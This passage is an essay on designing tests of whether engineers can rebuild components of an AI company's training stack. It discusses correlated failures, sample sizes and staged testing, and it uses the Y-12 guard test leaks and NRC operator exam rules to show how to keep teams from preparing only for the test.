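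Even separate firms may not be enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures. Ron and colleagues also found shared failures among AI agents. They tested 48 programs written by five agent systems in three programming languages and counted 429 shared failures, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A common error was to draw the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

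Greater variety does help somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

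In a rebuild test, the shared source might be a popular open-source training framework. If six outside teams all learned checkpointing from it, they may all assume that storage systems list files in the same order. Organisers should ask each team which frameworks it has used and try to recruit some teams with different experience. They should report the teams' answers with the result, so that readers can judge how many independent attempts it represents.

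### Matching the number to the claim

One success by a properly isolated outside team is enough to prove that outsiders can rebuild the component, although the organisers should still publish how many teams failed first. To show what a typical team could do, they need to test many teams, and ten is a reasonable minimum. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate among similar teams could still be one in four.

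The company must also decide whether its claim is about one component or the whole stack. If twenty teams rebuilt the same loader, the company would get a good estimate for the loader but almost no evidence about the program that schedules training jobs. If it can pay for twenty attempts and wants to know about the stack, it would do better to give ten components to two teams each. It would learn little about any single component, but would see whether success is common across the stack and which components to test again.

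Comparing kinds of team takes more teams than most companies will expect. Suppose four of five newcomer teams and two of five outside teams succeed using the same company documents. That gap is only weak evidence that newcomers do better, because if all ten teams were equally able and chance alone decided which six succeeded, the newcomers would have at least four of the successes about 26% of the time. A company that can test only five teams of each kind should compare how far they got as well as whether they finished.

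### Leaving out the key people

A component's original authors are often a single group, so a company cannot test several such groups. Testing the whole group shows what its members know together. The company can vary who is present by removing one or two important people and seeing whether the rest can still do the work.

Researchers who study open-source software address a similar question with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Avelino and colleagues estimated it by finding the fewest people who were main authors on at least half the files. The truck factor was one for 57% of the 1,932 projects they studied and two for another 25%.

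File authorship is an imperfect guide to which people a project depends on. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), researchers asked developers whether losing the people identified by an authorship-based method would cause trouble. Developers of 39% of the systems agreed, but many others said that somebody could take over. Authorship is probably an even worse guide when AI agents write the files, since an engineer may be recorded as the author of thousands of files that nobody has read. A rebuild without that engineer tests more directly whether the project depends on them.

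If five people built the loader, there are five ways to remove one of them and ten ways to remove two, which is too many to test on one loader. A practical test starts with the smallest group and adds people later, because nobody can unlearn what a colleague has explained. Three of the five begin the rebuild, while the other two work on something else and don't discuss it with them. If the three succeed, the company could probably cope without the other two. If they don't, one of the two joins on a date fixed in advance, and the organisers record what that person contributes.

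Removing one person at a time can miss a serious weakness. If only two engineers know that the loader depends on the order of its files, the group can manage when one is absent but not when both are. Close colleagues may also leave together, for instance to start a company. The organisers should start by removing two people who work closely together and whose help the others often need, which tests a bad but plausible case. To learn what an ordinary resignation would do, they should choose one person to remove at random and use a different component.

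Nourry and colleagues cite research in which developers who had abandoned an open-source project had a 35–55% chance of returning. A company may likewise be able to phone a former engineer, but that engineer may now work for a competitor, so the absent authors should not answer questions during the test.

### Stopping early and paying for more teams

The organisers can save money by testing teams in stages. If they only want to detect a problem, they can stop at the first failure. With a budget of 17 audits and a true failure rate of 25%, they would need about four audits on average. The budget still has to cover all 17, because they would need that many if every audit ended in a pass.

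If the aim is to show that outsiders can rebuild a component at all, the organisers can stop at the first success. They should not report one success in one attempt as a 100% success rate.

Claims about typical teams need more care, because each extra look at the results raises the risk of a false claim. Suppose a company wants to claim that more than half of outside teams would succeed. If the true rate is exactly half, five teams will all succeed 3.1% of the time, and at least seven of eight will succeed 3.5% of the time. Either rule alone keeps the risk of a false claim below 5%. But if the company tests five teams, then adds three more when exactly one has failed and accepts seven out of eight, the total risk is 5.1%. If it instead adds four teams and requires all four to succeed, the risk falls to 4.1%. If the true success rate is 90%, the first five teams will support the claim 59%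 of the time. The company should set the plan before the first team starts.

When teams are tested in stages, organisers who have seen one team struggle may explain the task better to the next. Simula ran its four projects at the same time because it wanted to treat every company alike. Organisers who test in stages should write down every answer they give and offer the same answers to later teams. Knight and Leveson handled questions by email and sent every team a correction when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification. If a correction is needed after the first team has finished, that team's result is no longer comparable with the others.

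Writing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Simula paid its four companies 130,000 euros in total. Organisers should also count their own time, since the cheapest company needed 155 hours of Simula's. Including Simula's time at 60 euros an hour reduces the cost ratio between the most expensive and cheapest projects from 6.4 to 3.4.

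The price per team can vary widely. Anda and colleagues estimated that they could have hired 40 companies in Eastern Europe for about what they paid the four. But cheaper engineers are useful to an AI company only if they are the kind of people it wants to learn about.

A company can also test more teams by giving each a smaller task. Knight and Leveson's 27 students spent about 48 hours each on their programs, or roughly 1,300 hours in total. In the invented loader example, four outside teams working from public sources would take 160 team days, which is about the same number of hours if each team is one person. But the students' programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that many faults in large systems arise where components connect. A company could use many small tests to estimate how often engineers succeed, then run one or two larger rebuilds to look for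 problems between components.

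## Keeping teams from preparing only for the test

Testing more teams doesn't help if they all knew the task in advance. Ten successes in a row might mean only that ten teams had practised rebuilding the same component. Such narrow preparation raises the test result without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. The people who test guards at US nuclear weapons sites and operators at US power reactors have dealt with this problem for decades.

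### Guards who had seen the attacks

Y-12, the Tennessee site where NNSA built its new Fogbank plant, also stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended it against four mock attacks meant to supply realistic data for the site's security plan. Live exercises there cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and used live ones to check some of the simulations. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. The guards won all four, which made the government's site manager suspicious.

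The Energy Department (DOE) Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but certain events revealed which one was under way. Richardson (2004), in *Statement of Herbert Richardson*, told Congress that the guards could therefore have identified the target as soon as an attack began. The two guards denied that watching the simulations had affected their actions or their instructions to others. The inspectors still concluded that nobody should rely on the results. The site therefore did not know whether it could stop the two attacks it had expected to lose.

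The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced less prepared guards with the best ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the target and the number of attackers three weeks ahead. The inspectors found these accounts convincing but had no documents to support them, and the two employees whom witnesses named denied passing on secret information.

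The security contractor had helped plan the tests its own guards took. NNSA agreed with the inspectors' recommendations that DOE reconsider this arrangement, take the findings into account when setting the contractor's fee, and check whether earlier judgements about the guards still held.

### What counts as real improvement

The accused employees said, plausibly, that training and tests both concentrated on the most vulnerable parts of the site, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. A test should encourage such training, because guards who have practised defending every vulnerable building are better prepared for a real attack. But witnesses also described special plans for the building due to be attacked in the test, some of which departed from the site's official plan. Those plans would be useless if real attackers chose another building.

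One way to judge preparation for a rebuild test is to ask whether it would still help if the organisers had picked a different component or a different month. Improving documentation across the whole stack would, because it helps anyone who later has to repair a component. A manual written only for the component managers expect to be tested helps much less.

Rehearsal is harder to classify, because authors who rebuild their checkpoint loader three times in the week before the test learn something about it. But the result no longer shows what they would remember in an ordinary month, and their success doesn't show whether they could rebuild the components they didn't practise. Putting the company's best engineers on the team for the day doesn't improve the company's ability to rebuild the stack, and they might be on holiday in a real emergency.

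### How the NRC examines reactor operators

Reactor operators spend much of their careers preparing for tests, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) intends. The federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires each operator to complete a requalification programme of no more than 24 months and to pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. A licence lasts six years, and operators must pass these tests to renew it, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

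Plants normally run the requalification tests themselves. The NRC runs them itself when it has lost confidence in a plant or thinks an inspection would not reveal enough. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, operators then take a written examination of up to three hours, carry out five short tasks, and respond as a crew to two simulated emergencies of about an hour each. The NRC expects plants to test people in the crews they normally work in, which makes it harder to assemble a special team for the test. If a crew fails, its members need retraining and another evaluation before they return to their duties.

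None of this is a surprise. The NRC notifies the plant at least 90 days ahead and confirms the operators' names at least 30 days ahead. It keeps the content secret instead, and varies it. The rules are most detailed for people seeking their first licence:

| Part of the first operating test | Limits on reuse |
|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | Every one must be new or significantly changed, with at least two events that did not appear in the plant's last two examinations |
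| Eleven tasks on plant systems | At most nine may come unchanged from the plant's collection, and at most three, drawn at random, from its last two examinations |
| Tasks where the usual method fails | Four to six of the eleven, including at least one that is new or significantly changed |

The limits are probably stricter for simulated emergencies because those test diagnosis, and an operator who recognises the emergency has nothing left to diagnose. By contrast, an operator who has memorised the steps for starting a diesel generator can do the job. Organisers of a rebuild test could likewise reuse a routine task, such as restarting a run from a checkpoint, but they should not reuse a design problem.

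Anyone at the nuclear plant who learns what is on the examination must sign a security agreement and may not teach or coach the candidates until it is over. Staff may not reveal how many tasks come from the existing collection. The NRC warns that a simulator may store traces of a planned emergency, such as a saved starting state or a list of equipment failures. An AI company would leave similar traces if it prepared a test in its ordinary systems. Engineers might notice a copy of the code with the loader missing, or a block of chips reserved under an unfamiliar name.

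Under an NRC (1999) rule, plants may write the examinations for their own new operators, subject to the agency's approval. This creates a conflict of interest like the one at Y-12, though an outside body reviews the content. The standards describe what examiners and plants should do, but they are not evidence of how often candidates still predict the questions.

### A test found in a patrol car

Under the NRC's *Integrity of examinations and tests*, an examination is compromised if any activity, "regardless of intent", affected its fair and consistent administration, or would have done so if undetected. The NRC can then change or cancel the examination, void the results, or suspend or revoke licences.

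The leak of a written test and its answers at Y-12 in 2012 shows why intent and timing should not matter. The test was for guards, not reactor operators, so the NRC's rule did not apply. After intruders broke into the site that July, DOE sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

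The inspectors had sent the test in an encrypted email to officials at the site, designated as "trusted agents", so that they could check its accuracy. One of them forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, who passed it to two officers. One of the officers described it at a daily meeting as a set of job knowledge questions and emailed it to the shift captains. From there it reached lieutenants and ordinary guards. Everyone involved said they had not meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test, but had no direct evidence against their claim.

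The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the questions. The company running Y-12 formally ordered the guard company to fix the problems behind the leak. The guard company later dismissed the officer who had emailed the captains, because it thought he had been untruthful about an altered copy of his message. DOE's testers began using emails that recipients could not forward, and they had someone check at least one test in person.

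They had shown the test to the contractor because federal officials at the site often lacked the detailed knowledge to check it. An AI company would have the same difficulty, since the people best able to spot a mistake in a task about the checkpoint loader are the engineers who wrote the loader. The organisers could ask one of those engineers to review the task in a closed room, then keep that person off the team and away from anyone who might take the test. For a component with three authors, this would remove a third of the team. The organisers could also have an AI system check the task, because the ban on AI help applies only to the people being tested. They would have to keep the system's logs where the company's engineers could not read them.

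### Authors rehearse

Original authors can prepare narrowly more easily than other teams because they have the code and know what they built. Comprehension audits give short notice to prevent this, which suits a ninety-minute meeting. A rebuild can occupy several engineers for weeks, and taking them away without warning could delay a training run or leave nobody to repair a fault. A less disruptive approach is to follow the NRC's example by announcing the dates well ahead and revealing the component only on the first morning. The organisers then need machines and materials ready for any component they might choose.

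Keeping the choice secret doesn't help if the authors built only one component, because they can guess what they will have to rebuild. The organisers should therefore give them an unexpected change, as they would newcomers, but partway through the work instead of at the end. In the loader test, they might announce that the loader must also detect a damaged file and fall back to the previous checkpoint. Authors who have memorised a solution will then have to work out where the new check belongs. The NRC's tasks in which the usual method fails are similar, except that the plant's procedures always contain an alternative, while a rebuild test can require something that no document covers.

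Changing the requirement means the organisers have to write and check two versions of the task, and a late change may penalise a team for having nearly finished. Teams can be compared only if they all get the same change at the same stage. The organisers must also find a new change each time, because the authors will remember the last one.

### Newcomers get coached

Even if the original authors give no advice during the test, they can still coach the newcomers beforehand. The NRC's ban on coaching would prevent this, but at an AI company it would also interrupt ordinary training, since new hires need to ask their colleagues questions. A better approach is to choose the component shortly before the test and apply the ban only to people who know which one was chosen. The NRC normally begins restricting members of a requalification examination team no more than 60 days before the exam.

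The authors might guess the component anyway and rush to improve its manual. To guard against this, the organisers can save a copy of all the documents before they choose the component, and give the newcomers that copy. The drawback is that the test won't reflect any real improvements made in the last few weeks.

Managers could also send their strongest recruits. At Y-12, the guard company dealt with the problem of standby guards by taking a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. An AI company could save a list of eligible newcomers on a date that nobody knew in advance, then draw the team from it at random. Some of those drawn will be ill or busy with urgent work, so the organisers should decide beforehand which excuses they will accept, and draw replacements at random too.

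The company can soon run out of newcomers, because anyone who has taken one test knows how the tests work. If 20 newcomers are eligible each year and each team has four members, the company can run five tests a year without reusing anyone. Reactor operators take tests every year, which works because the content changes and their job is to stay in practice. The company can reuse authors in the same way if it varies the components or the requirements. It should use newcomers only once if it wants to know how well the documents work for real newcomers.

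Several teams can do the same task if they don't talk to one another. The NRC allows different crews to face the same simulated emergency on the same day if examiners keep them apart until all have finished. Even during the 2003 exercise at Y-12, word reportedly spread among the guards after the first attack about the order of the remaining ones. A company can't isolate people for weeks, so it should start the teams at the same time or give them different components.

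### Outsiders study ahead, or the company picks them

Outside engineers may read about checkpoints before the test begins. This makes the rebuild look faster than it was, although reading public material isn't cheating. The organisers can tell recruits only that the work involves training software, reveal the component on the first day, and count any preparation they assign as working time. However, some recruits may then turn out to know little about that kind of component.

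How the team is chosen is a bigger risk. A company has a reason to hire exceptional engineers if it wants to show it could recover from a disaster, and weak ones if it wants to show its methods are hard to copy. An independent organiser should therefore set the entry requirements, recruit more people than the test needs, and draw the team at random. The company would probably have to pay those who aren't drawn for keeping their time free.

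Outsiders who worked only from public sources could rebuild a different component later, but by then they would know the test format and perhaps what the graders look for. Using each team only once is safer, but recruiting a new team and checking it for leaks every time is expensive.

### Drawing two modules out of twelve

Suppose a company divides its stack into 12 modules, each small enough for a team to rebuild, and the team has secretly rehearsed four of them. An independent examiner draws two at random. Of the 66 possible pairs, 6 contain only rehearsed modules, so the chance that the team has rehearsed both is about 9%.

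| Modules rehearsed | Chance that both of two drawn were rehearsed | Chance that all of three drawn were rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 2% |
| 6 | 23% | 9% |
| 8 | 42% | 25% |
| 10 | 68% | 55% |

If the test draws two of the 12 modules at random, the team would have to practise nine to have a better than even chance of having rehearsed both. That practice would teach it to rebuild most of the stack, which is much of what the company wanted.

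A random draw doesn't remove the benefit of rehearsal. The team has rehearsed exactly one module in 32 of the 66 pairs and both in another 6, so the chance that rehearsal helps with at least one is 38 in 66, or 58%. But if the team can now rebuild four modules because it practised them, the company really does have that ability on the day of the test. Over many draws, those four will make up a third of the modules drawn, which matches their share of the stack. If the team chooses the modules itself, it may choose from those four every time.

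Drawing modules at random is expensive because the organisers need a task and pass criteria for all 12, although they will use only two. They could draw early and prepare just those two, but then more people would know the choice for longer. The full set is probably worth the money if the company plans to test every year.

If the pool of tasks is large enough, the organisers may not need to keep it secret. The NRC lets a plant show its operators the whole collection of written requalification questions once the collection has at least 700 in the right format. An examination uses only 30 to 40, and the NRC expects the plant to write or review at least 150 a year. Twelve modules are far too few, because a team could memorise a solution to each. The company could still publish the list of modules and keep the detailed requirements secret.

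### Measuring what rehearsal adds

The inspectors at Y-12 could not tell how much the guards had gained from watching the simulations, because there was no comparable exercise in which nobody had seen them. A company can make that comparison in its own test by announcing some modules in advance and keeping others secret.

Suppose two teams each rebuild the checkpoint loader and the training job scheduler. Two months before the test, the organisers tell one team, chosen at random, about the loader and the other about the scheduler. Each rebuild gets a score out of ten. These scores are invented.

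| | Loader | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 9 (announced) | 5 (unannounced) |
| Team 2 | 6 (unannounced) | 7 (announced) |

Team 1 scored four points higher on the loader, which it knew about in advance, but the loader may be the easier module. Team 2 scored one point higher on the module it knew about. Each team and each module appears once in each condition, so averaging the two differences cancels out team strength and module difficulty. The estimated effect of the announcement is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 points, assuming that advance notice helps equally with both modules. One bad day could produce a gap of this size, so two teams are too few for a firm estimate, and the company should repeat the comparison with other pairs of teams.

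The announced rebuilds average 8 points, compared with 5.5 for the unannounced ones. The lower figure is a better guide to how the company would cope with a real failure, because nobody would have two months to prepare.

Narrow preparation may not account for all of the 2.5-point gap. A team that knows the loader will be tested may memorise one solution, or it may learn how the storage system works. To tell which happened, the organisers can change a requirement partway through both rebuilds and score that part separately. If the advantage disappears there, the team probably learned a solution without understanding the design. If most of it remains, the announcement led to real learning, and the company might want to announce more modules. The most useful preparation also raises scores on unannounced modules, which makes the gap smaller.

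A small gap can also mean that the secret modules leaked, because both sets of scores would then reflect rehearsal. Before the test starts, the organisers should therefore write down what they expect each team to score. At Y-12, the manager became suspicious only because a simulation had predicted two defeats. A surprisingly good result is reason to find out who knew about the task beforehand, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the prediction may be wrong.
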